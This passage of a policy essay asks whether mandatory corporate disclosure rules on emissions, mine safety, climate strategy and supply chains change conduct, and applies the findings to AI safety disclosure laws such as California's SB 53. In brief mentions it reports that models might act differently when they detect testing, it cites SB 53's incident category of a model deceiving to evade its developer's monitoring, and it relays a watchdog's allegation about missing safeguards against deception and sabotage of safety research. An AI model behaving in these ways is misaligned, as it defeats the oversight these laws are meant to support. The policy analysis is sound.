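The clearest evidence that companies shift emissions in response to reporting rules comes from the United States, where the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large facilities to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang found that power plants under the programme lowered their emission rates, but that companies with both reporting and non-reporting plants moved some emissions to the plants that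 didn't report. An AI rule that covers only models above a size threshold would invite the same response.

Tomar studied the same programme and also found that facilities cut their emissions. Jouvenot and Krueger summarize his explanation as learning from peers, where a plant manager sees that similar plants emit less and works out why. Tomar had to estimate facilities' emissions from before the programme began, so his baseline is less certain than the European one. The US programme doesn't require companies to put their total emissions in their annual reports, so his result suggests that a public database can lead to cuts without that requirement.

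Reporting by investors raises a similar problem of shifting. Mésonnier and Nguyen, in *Showing off Cleaner Hands* (2021), found that French institutional investors who had to report on climate cut their financing of fossil-fuel companies compared with investors outside the rule. The rule changed what these investors did, but whether it reduced emissions depends on who bought what they sold. If another fund takes over an oil company's bonds on the same terms, the French investor's figures improve while the oil company carries on as before.

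### A Chinese rule that needed help

In June 2021 China's securities regulator told listed companies to add an environmental and social section to their annual reports, and encouraged them to use it to describe what they had done to reduce carbon emissions and with what results. It didn't ask for total emissions. *Navigating Emission Reduction* (Huang, Lu and Zhang 2024, preliminary draft) compared companies that did so with companies that ticked "not applicable". In a matched sample of 492 companies, those that described their efforts cut their emissions per yuan of sales by 7.5% relative to the others.

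Huang and colleagues found a significant cut only in provinces that had more agencies to measure and check emissions, or where the central bank lent cheaply to banks that financed green projects. Regional rewards paid only after a project succeeded helped companies with experience of carbon trading but had no detectable effect on the rest. Many companies apparently wanted to cut emissions but didn't know how or couldn't pay for it.

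The comparison is weak because companies chose which group they were in. Huang and colleagues concede that a company already cutting emissions had more reason to write about it. Listed companies in China don't have to publish their emissions, so a data provider estimated many of the figures. The study covers only one year under the rule, 2021, and half of that year had passed before the regulator announced the rule.

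The study complicates the case for figures, because a requirement to describe emissions efforts in words seems to have been accompanied by a real cut in emissions. But the disclosures had unusual readers. Local officials had their own carbon targets to meet, and some told the researchers that they assessed each company's emissions separately. In a survey of board secretaries, 45% of those whose companies had made the disclosure said they had increased their efforts in response. Nearly all of that group said this was because the rule fitted the direction of national policy. A description in words may be enough when the reader is a government that already has the figures and can punish the company.

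### Mine-safety records that were already public

All these rules changed what outsiders could easily find out, and most made someone inside the company calculate a figure, so it is hard to tell whether the annual report itself matters. A US rule on mines comes closest to isolating the report's effect.

American mines have long had to report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, whose inspectors also write citations for violations. The agency publishes both on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required companies that file with the SEC to repeat much of this information in their financial reports. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these companies must list violations, orders, citations, penalties, legal actions and deaths in their periodic reports. They must also file a Form 8-K when they receive certain serious orders, such as an imminent danger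 order, which an inspector issues when miners are at immediate risk.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. The sample included 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. After the rule, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. An earlier version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put both declines at about 10%, so this estimate changed less between drafts than the British one.

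Mine owners already collected the data and anyone could read it, so if the comparison is sound, something about the financial report must have made the difference. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes evidence that investors were the reason. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on a Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Share prices also reacted more negatively. Christensen and colleagues call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". Executives may have played a part too, since chief executives have to sign the annual report even if they never looked at the agency's website.

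Safety wasn't free. Productivity fell by 0.9% compared with mines outside the rule, which suggests that companies did more than tidy up their records.

The study has two weaknesses. Congress required the disclosures a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, and the disaster may have frightened large listed owners more than small private ones. Companies also report their own injuries and might report fewer once investors are reading. Citations are less open to this second problem because government inspectors write them, and they fell nearly as much as injuries did. The study divides citations by inspection hours, so a mine doesn't look safer just because inspectors came less often.

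The result supports giving investors important AI safety facts even when a developer has already published them elsewhere. This works only if the facts exist. The mine rule required companies to include information from an official record in their annual reports, but no government keeps a comparable record of AI developers' safety violations.

### Is there a tonne of carbon for AI?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a company can add up its tonnes across factories, and a reader can compare a cement maker with its rivals or with itself last year. Companies also know how to reduce the total, by using less fuel or burning gas instead of coal. Downar and colleagues cite further conditions for disclosure to change what companies do, from a survey by Hombach and Sellhorn. The reporting standard must be precise, someone must enforce it, the information must matter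 to the company's value, and managers must have both the power and the motive to improve the result.

Mine injuries pass most of these tests. The table applies the simplest of them to figures that a government could ask of AI developers.

| Possible figure | Common unit? | Known way to improve it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Yes, arithmetic operations | Yes, train smaller models | Measures the scale of the model, not the care taken with it |
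| Electricity used | Yes | Yes | Has little to do with misuse or loss of control |
| Days of testing before release | Yes, if the law defines a day | Yes | A day of poor testing counts as much as a good one |
| Serious incidents | Only if the law defines "serious" | Partly | Companies that look harder find more |
| Harmful requests answered in a standard test | Yes, a percentage | Yes, safety training and filters | Developers can train for the test |
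| Estimated chance of a catastrophe | In name only | Disputed | Honest experts could differ a thousandfold |

The figures with the clearest units are the poorest measures of danger. Computing power is useful for deciding which developers a law should cover, as state laws already do, but it is a poor measure of risk because a small model with no safeguards can be more dangerous than a large one with good safeguards. The number of days spent testing a model is closer to the conduct a regulator cares about, and a rival or journalist could easily compare it across developers. But it measures effort, and a developer under pressure could keep the model in testing for 90 days while its engineers worked on something else.

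AI incident counts look most like mine injury counts, and they also need to be converted to rates. Suppose one developer reports 30 serious incidents among 600 million users and another reports 10 among 50 million. The first has three times as many incidents but only a quarter of the rate, 5 per 100 million users against 20. Even the rate misleads if the first developer barely monitors its users, because it would miss incidents. Different kinds of incidents are also hard to add together. Climate scientists have worked out how many tonnes of carbon dioxide equal a tonne of methane, but there is no agreed way to weigh leaked medical records against a chatbot-assisted suicide. A government could set such weights, but they would reflect its values more than any measurement.

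Incident counts also can't show whether developers are reducing the risk of the worst harms, because those harms are too rare. Mines have enough injuries each year for a 13% fall to show up in the data. A developer whose model might help someone cause a pandemic could report zero incidents every year, whether or not it was careful.

The most promising measure to copy is mine citations per inspection hour. A government testing body could spend the same number of hours, say 200, trying to make each new frontier model help with a list of forbidden tasks, and the developer would have to print the number of successes in its annual report. All developers would report the same unit, and they wouldn't control the measurement. Testers could change their methods each time, which would make it harder to train a model for the test. Developers know several ways to lower the number, such as better filters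 or more safety training, although none of them works completely.

Such a figure would still be a worse measure than tonnes of carbon. Testers would get better with practice, so a developer's score could worsen while its model improved, and only models tested at about the same time would be comparable. A model might also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested, a problem that does not arise when inspecting a mine tunnel. The figure would cover only dangers that someone had thought to list. It would work better for misuse than for loss of control, for which developers have neither an agreed test nor a proven remedy.

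## Asking for narrative: climate strategy and supply-chain statements

When a risk has no agreed measure, as with loss of control, a government can still require developers to give a narrative account of how they assess the danger and what they are doing about it. The closest precedents are rules and voluntary codes under which companies describe their climate plans or their efforts to keep forced labour out of their supply chains. Companies responded by writing far more, often in vaguer terms. Researchers have found changes in conduct under some of these rules but not under others.

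### What the climate task force asked for

The most influential template came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a group of 32 people from business and finance. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set it up in 2015. The Board's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) cover four areas, which the TCFD divided into 11 recommended disclosures. The last column of the table lists what each area might mean for an AI developer.

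| Area | What a company should describe | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risk, and what managers do about it | Who can stop a model's release |
| Strategy | The risks and opportunities it sees, their effect on the business, and how it would fare in different climate futures | What it would do if a model proved able to help make a weapon |
| Risk management | How it finds and handles climate risks | How it chooses its tests and acts on the results |
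| Metrics and targets | The measures it uses, its emissions, and its progress against targets | Test results, incident counts, and the results that would halt a release |

Governance and risk management are the easiest areas to write about, because a company can describe its committees without revealing how much danger it is in. Outsiders learn more from strategy and metrics. The recommendations were voluntary, and a company could announce its support without following all of them. According to figures from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which has taken over the task force's work, more than 2,000 companies and associations eventually announced their support, but in 2023 only 2% of the companies under review reported on all 11 points (cited in Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework*).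 Only 11% described how they would fare in different climate futures.

### Measuring vague promises with ClimateBERT

Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke wanted to know what supporters of the TCFD wrote in their annual reports. There were too many reports to read by hand, so they built ClimateBERT, a language model that recognizes and sorts text about climate. They further trained a general language model on about two million paragraphs from news stories, research abstracts and company reports. They then trained it on sentences that people had labelled, so that it could apply the same labels to new text.

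*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), the first study by Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, covered more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues report that these companies' disclosure on the four areas rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote very little about strategy or metrics. An AI developer could be just as selective by describing its safety committee at length and leaving out its test results.

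Bingler and colleagues thought a legal duty might help, because French companies disclosed much more, including on strategy and metrics, after France made climate reporting compulsory for large financial institutions in 2016. But this compares one country with the rest, and French companies may have differed in other ways.

The second study, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured vagueness directly. ClimateBERT picked out each sentence in which a company described a climate commitment or action, and judged whether it was specific. The cheap talk index is the share that were not:

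cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

Suppose an annual report contains 20 commitments. Eight resemble "we will cut emissions from our factories by 30% by 2030", and 12 resemble "we are committed to a sustainable future". The index is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index. Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments grew by nearly 20%, while vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones. TCFD supporters were vaguer than other companies. Their slides put the difference at about 4 percentage points after adjusting for country, sector and finances. In the years from 2017, when the recommendations existed, the difference was about 2.5 points and only borderline significant. This is weak evidence that supporting the TCFD made companies vaguer, but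 there is no sign that it made them more specific.

The association with investor pressure was more encouraging. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, selects large emitters and presses them to act. The companies it targeted scored about 4 points lower on the index than others, both over the whole decade and in the later years. This suggests that an AI developer may write more precisely when someone with influence asks follow-up questions than when it signs up to a reporting code.

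### Did vague companies emit more?

The analysis in the cheap talk study's slides relates a company's cheap talk index to the change in its emissions in the same year. It therefore can't show that vague companies go on to pollute more, though people often cite the study as evidence that they do. It found no significant relationship over 2010 to 2020. In 2017 to 2020, vaguer companies did increase their total emissions more, but the result for emissions from their own sites and purchased energy was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Total emissions include Scope 3, much of which data providers have to estimate.

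Even a strong correlation would leave the cause unclear. A fast-growing company emits more, and may avoid precise promises because it knows it can't keep them. The index also measures wording, so a company that sets an exact target and misses it scores better than one that insulates its factories but describes the work badly.

Other research has found that what companies say about climate can be informative. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) studied managers' remarks on earnings calls, where they discuss results with analysts. Across 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024, those that talked about climate more than their size, industry and other characteristics would predict went on to cut their carbon emissions. These managers chose to raise the subject, and analysts could question them about it. A compulsory section is a weaker signal, because a company's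 rivals have to fill it in too.

### When governments made the narrative compulsory

New Zealand is the best test of a full narrative mandate. It was the first country to make comprehensive climate reporting compulsory. The requirement covered about 170 large listed companies, banks, insurers and investment managers, starting with financial years that began in 2023. The standards follow the TCFD's four areas. The country's reporting standard-setter commissioned Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues to evaluate them.

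The text improved a great deal. The evaluators turned the standards into 58 yes-or-no questions and used language models to look for the answers in more than 700 documents. The average number of relevant passages per question rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2023. In interviews, managers also described better processes, saying that boards paid more attention and departments cooperated more.

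The evidence that companies changed their conduct is much weaker. In a 2025 survey, companies rated the effect on their disclosure practices at 6.7 out of 10, and the effect on their efforts to cut carbon at 4.6. Neither the breadth nor the depth of a company's disclosure was significantly related to its emissions per unit of revenue in the following year. Gehricke and colleagues suggest that companies need longer to replace equipment, which is plausible, since the study had emissions data following only the first compulsory year. But interviewees also said that few people read the reports, and many companies kept the work separate from their strategy and financial planning, problems that more time wouldn't necessarily solve.

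Fund managers can act faster because they can sell shares in a polluting company within hours. The carbon intensity of New Zealand funds fell after the mandate began, and the evaluation treats this as evidence that the rule was changing investment decisions. But carbon intensity fell by a similar amount in funds outside the rule, so a difference-in-differences comparison shows no effect of the rule on it. Funds under the rule improved the environmental ratings of their holdings slightly more than other funds did. The rule may have influenced the whole market, but this comparison can't detect such an effect.

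This result is less hopeful than an earlier reading of the New Zealand evidence. *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) cites *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) as showing that the mandate moved investment towards lower-carbon assets.

Bax and colleagues studied the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which first applied to the 2024 financial year. In reports from 50 of the eurozone's largest listed companies, the median cheap talk index rose from 0.550 before the directive to 0.592 after it. Companies also wrote more about risk. Before the directive, they typically had about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks, and afterwards the numbers were roughly equal. An AI rule could similarly lead developers to name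 more dangers but make vaguer promises about them. The study covers only one year under the directive and has no comparison group, so something else may have caused the change. Lawyers may also have chosen cautious wording for the first year and could relax it later.

The UK evidence so far is mainly about what companies write. *Disclosure Dynamism* (González Cortés, Lodh and colleagues, 2025) found that climate claims by the country's 100 largest listed companies rose from 2016 to 2023, a period that includes the start of compulsory TCFD reporting in April 2022. The study counted claims but did not test whether emissions fell. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026) reviewed the British evidence and concluded that nobody yet knows whether these broader reporting duties will cut emissions, as the 2013 duty to publish emissions figures apparently did.

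### An EU duty that companies acted on early

Narrative reporting had a better result under an older EU law. Starting with the 2017 financial year, Directive 2014/95 required large listed companies to report on environmental, social and employee matters, human rights and corruption, but gave them considerable freedom in how they did so. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies covered by the directive increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, and started doing so before the requirement took effect.

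A company that will have to describe its human rights policy in 2018 has a reason to write one in 2016. AI developers might likewise add tests after a legislature passes a disclosure law but before their first report is due, so an evaluator who compares conduct just before and just after that report would underestimate the law's effect. If a company's score rises from 50 to 56, but four of the six points come before the comparison begins, the evaluator would credit the law with only two. Starting the comparison earlier would include those four points, but the longer the period covered, the more likely that something unrelated caused the change.

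CSR activity is also a broad outcome, because a new policy or committee can count even if workers and neighbours notice no difference. Peirce's warning about superfluous oversight of AI applies here. Ratings of companies' social and environmental performance have a related weakness, because they are partly based on disclosure. In New Zealand, fuller reports predicted better ratings from one agency before the mandate, but the advantage disappeared once everybody had to report. A safety scorecard for AI developers could have the same weakness if it awarded points for publishing a policy.

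Other research is less positive about compulsory reporting. The University of Auckland's *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024) describes research co-authored by the accounting professor Charl de Villiers that found disclosure doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

### Supply-chain statements in Britain and California

Laws on forced labour allow a closer comparison, because Britain and California made similar demands of similar companies. Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million. Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it took to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains, or say that it took none. The act lists six optional topics for the statement, such as staff training and checks on suppliers. The board must approve the statement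 and a director must sign it. If a company publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order it to comply, but the act sets no fine for failing to publish.

Official reviews were critical. An independent review for the government, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, reported in 2019 that an estimated 40% of the companies covered were not complying, and that some others treated the statement as a box-ticking exercise. It recommended making the six topics compulsory, ending the option to report that no steps had been taken, introducing fines, and making a named board member accountable. A 2022 study of 100 large companies by the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British company reporting, found that about one in ten had no statement and that only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for a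 duty to investigate supply chains, which would require companies to do more than describe the steps they choose to take.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a charity, collected thousands of the statements and scored those of the largest companies. A poor score could embarrass a well-known retailer, but probably meant little to a company the public had never heard of. In 2021, the charity reported that the government had not obtained a court order against a single company.

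California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act took effect in 2012. It covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million. They must disclose to what extent, if any, they check their supply chains for forced labour, audit suppliers, require suppliers to certify that they follow the law, hold their own staff and contractors to company standards, and train managers. A company can comply by stating that it does none of these things. As in Britain, the state can seek a court order, but the law sets no fine.

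Even so, Guoman She's *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022) found that companies under the law did more to check their suppliers, and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved. This is stronger evidence than a count of new policies, because some of the change reached the people the law was meant to protect. The effects were larger for companies under more pressure from campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* also attributes the extra checks to closer outside scrutiny.

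A company can also respond to a disclosure duty by changing suppliers. *Migration of Global Supply Chains* found that after countries made environmental, social and governance reporting compulsory, companies chose more new suppliers in places with weaker enforcement and less public information. An AI developer could similarly give risky work to a contractor whose practices it doesn't have to describe.

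### Conflict minerals and questions companies couldn't answer

The US conflict-minerals rule requires companies that file with the SEC to report a specific fact, namely whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. Companies with reason to think it did must investigate further and describe what they found. Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act because armed groups in Congo were making money from mines.

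The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a sample of the first conflict-minerals filings, from 2014. It estimated that 67% of companies could not determine where their minerals came from, and none could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups. A phone maker may be many suppliers away from a mine, and a smelter in between may combine ore from several countries. By the following year, about half the companies could make at least a preliminary finding about origin, so the duty to report apparently prompted some of them to investigate.

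Tracing improved, but the GAO reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and that violence had spread around small, informal gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals the rule covers. The rule's most pointed requirement was that companies label some products as not found to be "DRC conflict free", but a federal appeals court held that this violated their freedom of speech.

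AI developers would face similar difficulties if a law required them to say whether a model could ever help someone cause a catastrophe. An honest developer might have to say that it didn't know, but it could say which dangerous abilities it had looked for, how, and what it found. Companies that only use AI are even more like the phone makers, because they depend on a supplier for almost everything they could report about the model.

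### Which differences explain the results

The table compares the five compulsory regimes with evidence on more than the wording of reports.

| Regime | What companies must describe | Outside scorers | Penalty | Who is responsible | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California supply chains | Five named practices | Campaign groups, investors | Court order | Nobody named | More checks, better supplier performance |
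| UK Modern Slavery Act | Any steps taken, or none | Charities, investors | Court order | A director signs | Little direct evidence; many statements missing |
| US conflict minerals | Origin of four minerals | Campaign groups | SEC enforcement, liability for false filings | An executive signs | Some investigation, no fall in violence |
| EU directive of 2014 | Policies and risks in broad areas | Rating agencies | Varies by country | The whole board | More CSR activity |
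| New Zealand climate reports | Detailed points in four areas | Rating agencies, few other readers | Liability for companies and directors | Directors | Better processes, no clear link with emissions |

Penalties and signatures don't explain where disclosure laws led to change. California's law imposed no fine and made no director responsible, yet some of the best evidence of change comes from there. The UK required a director's signature, and many companies still published nothing. The conflict-minerals rule was enforceable under securities law, but companies still couldn't get information their suppliers didn't have. Penalties probably still matter for getting companies to publish statements at all, which is where the UK law failed most visibly.

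How the requirement is written is a better explanation. Each of California's five items is something a company can choose to do, and a company that doesn't audit its suppliers has to say so. A British company could fill its statement with descriptions of its values. Specificity alone isn't enough, because New Zealand's standards were detailed and the conflict-minerals rule was narrower still. California's items were also within the company's control and closely tied to the harm.

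Disclosure also seems to have more effect when its readers have influence. The evidence here is firmer because Guoman She compared companies under the same law and found larger effects where campaigners and shareholders pressed harder. Companies in New Zealand complained that hardly anyone read their reports. In China, officials who already tracked companies' emissions may have applied similar pressure. Scores alone are probably not enough, since British statements were scored too.

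The comparison between Britain and California is seriously limited because the California study measured what companies did, while the British reviews mostly examined what they published. Some British companies may have improved their supply chains without anyone measuring it. The five regimes also differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

Still, an AI rule could be based on either law. One based on the British act would require a developer to describe the steps it takes to prevent catastrophic misuse, and the developer could reply that it has robust processes and takes safety seriously. One based on California's would require the developer to state whether outsiders tested a given model before its release, how long they had, and whether the developer changed or delayed anything as a result. Both rules would require only disclosure, but a developer that had done nothing would have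 to say so only under the second.

### The retreat from climate reporting

Several governments are cutting back climate reporting before researchers can measure its longer-term effects. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to reduce the number of companies under the sustainability reporting directive from about 50,000 to about 10,000, according to Gehricke and colleagues. New Zealand announced in October 2025 that it would exempt managed investment schemes and raise the size threshold for listed companies from NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion, leaving fewer than 80 of about 170 organizations under the rule. In California a federal appeals court temporarily blocked SB 261, which requires TCFD-style reports on climate risk, after business groups argued that it compelled speech. The court did not block SB 253, a companion law that requires emissions figures. American AI developers could bring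 the same free-speech challenge against a duty to write about risk. The SEC adopted a climate rule in March 2024 but suspended it before it took effect. The agency later stopped defending the rule in court and proposed rescinding it in June 2026, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*. Other countries are expanding their requirements. Australia began phasing in compulsory reports in 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (2025) predicts that the ISSB's climate standards will eventually bind at least 40% of companies worldwide, measured by market value.

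## Choosing the annual report, a safety report or an incident notice

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require frontier developers to write separate safety documents and to alert officials quickly to serious incidents. These governments have gone furthest with AI disclosure, and they have mostly avoided using the annual report. A new rule could use annual reports, safety reports, incident notices or a combination of them.

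| | Annual report | Safety framework and model reports | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors, their lawyers, SEC staff | Researchers, watchdogs, rival developers, state lawyers | A government office, sometimes the public |
| Timing | Once a year | Framework reviewed yearly, plus a report with each new model | Hours or days after the incident |
| Legal test | Would a reasonable investor care? | Is the model large enough for the law to cover it? | Was the harm or danger serious enough? |
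| Private companies | Mostly outside it | Covered | Covered |

An annual report comes too late to influence most decisions about a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but an annual report on that year would come out in 2027. Annual reports are better suited to facts that change slowly, such as how many people work on safety and whether any of them can stop a release. They also put those facts in front of people who control money. That seems to have mattered for American mines, even though their safety records were already public.

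The legal test is a bigger obstacle because it depends on what matters to shareholders, and a catastrophe can be too unlikely to matter to them. The state safety laws therefore define the danger by deaths, injuries and property damage instead.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it a pared-back successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

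The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

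Smaller frontier developers have some duties under SB 53, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no sales must report a serious incident, but the law sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

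The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must then follow them, which goes beyond disclosure. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A Californian developer can comply with the law by publishing a weak framework, just as a British company can with a weak slavery statement. But California can fine a developer that publishes a demanding framework and ignores it, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

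A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. The item on evaluators resembles California's supply-chain law, because a developer that used none has to disclose that. However, the report can come out at the same time as the model, too late for readers to object.

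A model can do damage before any customer sees it, but SB 53 requires no public report on models that a company uses only internally. Instead, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

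- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

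The office must review developers' reports, but the public has no right to see them. From January 2027, the office must give legislators and the governor an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. Large developers are also barred from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

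*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The statute relies much more on trust than on checking, and it gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's tests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, but its new protections cover only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents.

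The Carnegie report also suggests judging the law by whether it gives legislators better evidence for later laws. This is one of the law's purposes, and the law could achieve it without changing any developer's conduct.

### What New York, Illinois and the EU do differently

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
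| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies SB 53's framework and most of its transparency report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the differences. Large frontier developers can't develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. They must name their main owners in the statement and renew it every two years. They also help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial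 Services. Unlike SB 53, the act doesn't protect whistleblowers.

The New York office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it could close a gap in the law quickly. In California, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise definitions, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The department must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

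Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act otherwise generally follows the other two states' laws.

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models and has no revenue threshold. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks, so it regulates conduct directly. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the main reader is the regulator.

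The code also sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act's fines can be far larger than the American ones, and a developer with €10 billion of turnover could owe €300 million.

### Lessons from the SEC's cyber-incident rule

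Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks in a Form 8-K within four business days. A company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the business.

The four days start when the company decides that the attack is material. If it discovers an attack on a Monday and concludes two weeks later that investors would care, its filing is due that Friday, 18 days after the discovery. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but an outsider would struggle to prove that two weeks was unreasonable.

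New York's law leaves developers less room to delay an incident notice. Its 72 hours can start either when the developer concludes that a critical incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, so putting off a formal decision doesn't necessarily extend the deadline. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which is vaguer.

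Listed companies also struggled with the threshold. Some used the new section of the form for attacks they had judged immaterial or had not yet assessed. In May 2024 Gerding, the SEC official who also wrote about AI disclosure, asked them to report such attacks under another heading, so that investors could tell which were serious. An AI rule that encourages voluntary reports should likewise keep them separate from compulsory ones.

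The third difficulty is whether to make the notice public. A Form 8-K is public, although the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. Investors can use the information, but criminals can too, which gives companies a reason to leave out detail. Companies can be franker in California's confidential notices. But SB 53 only provides for officials to share these with legislators and other government bodies, not for warning a company that might be the next victim.

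### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, making it the first model to reach that level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

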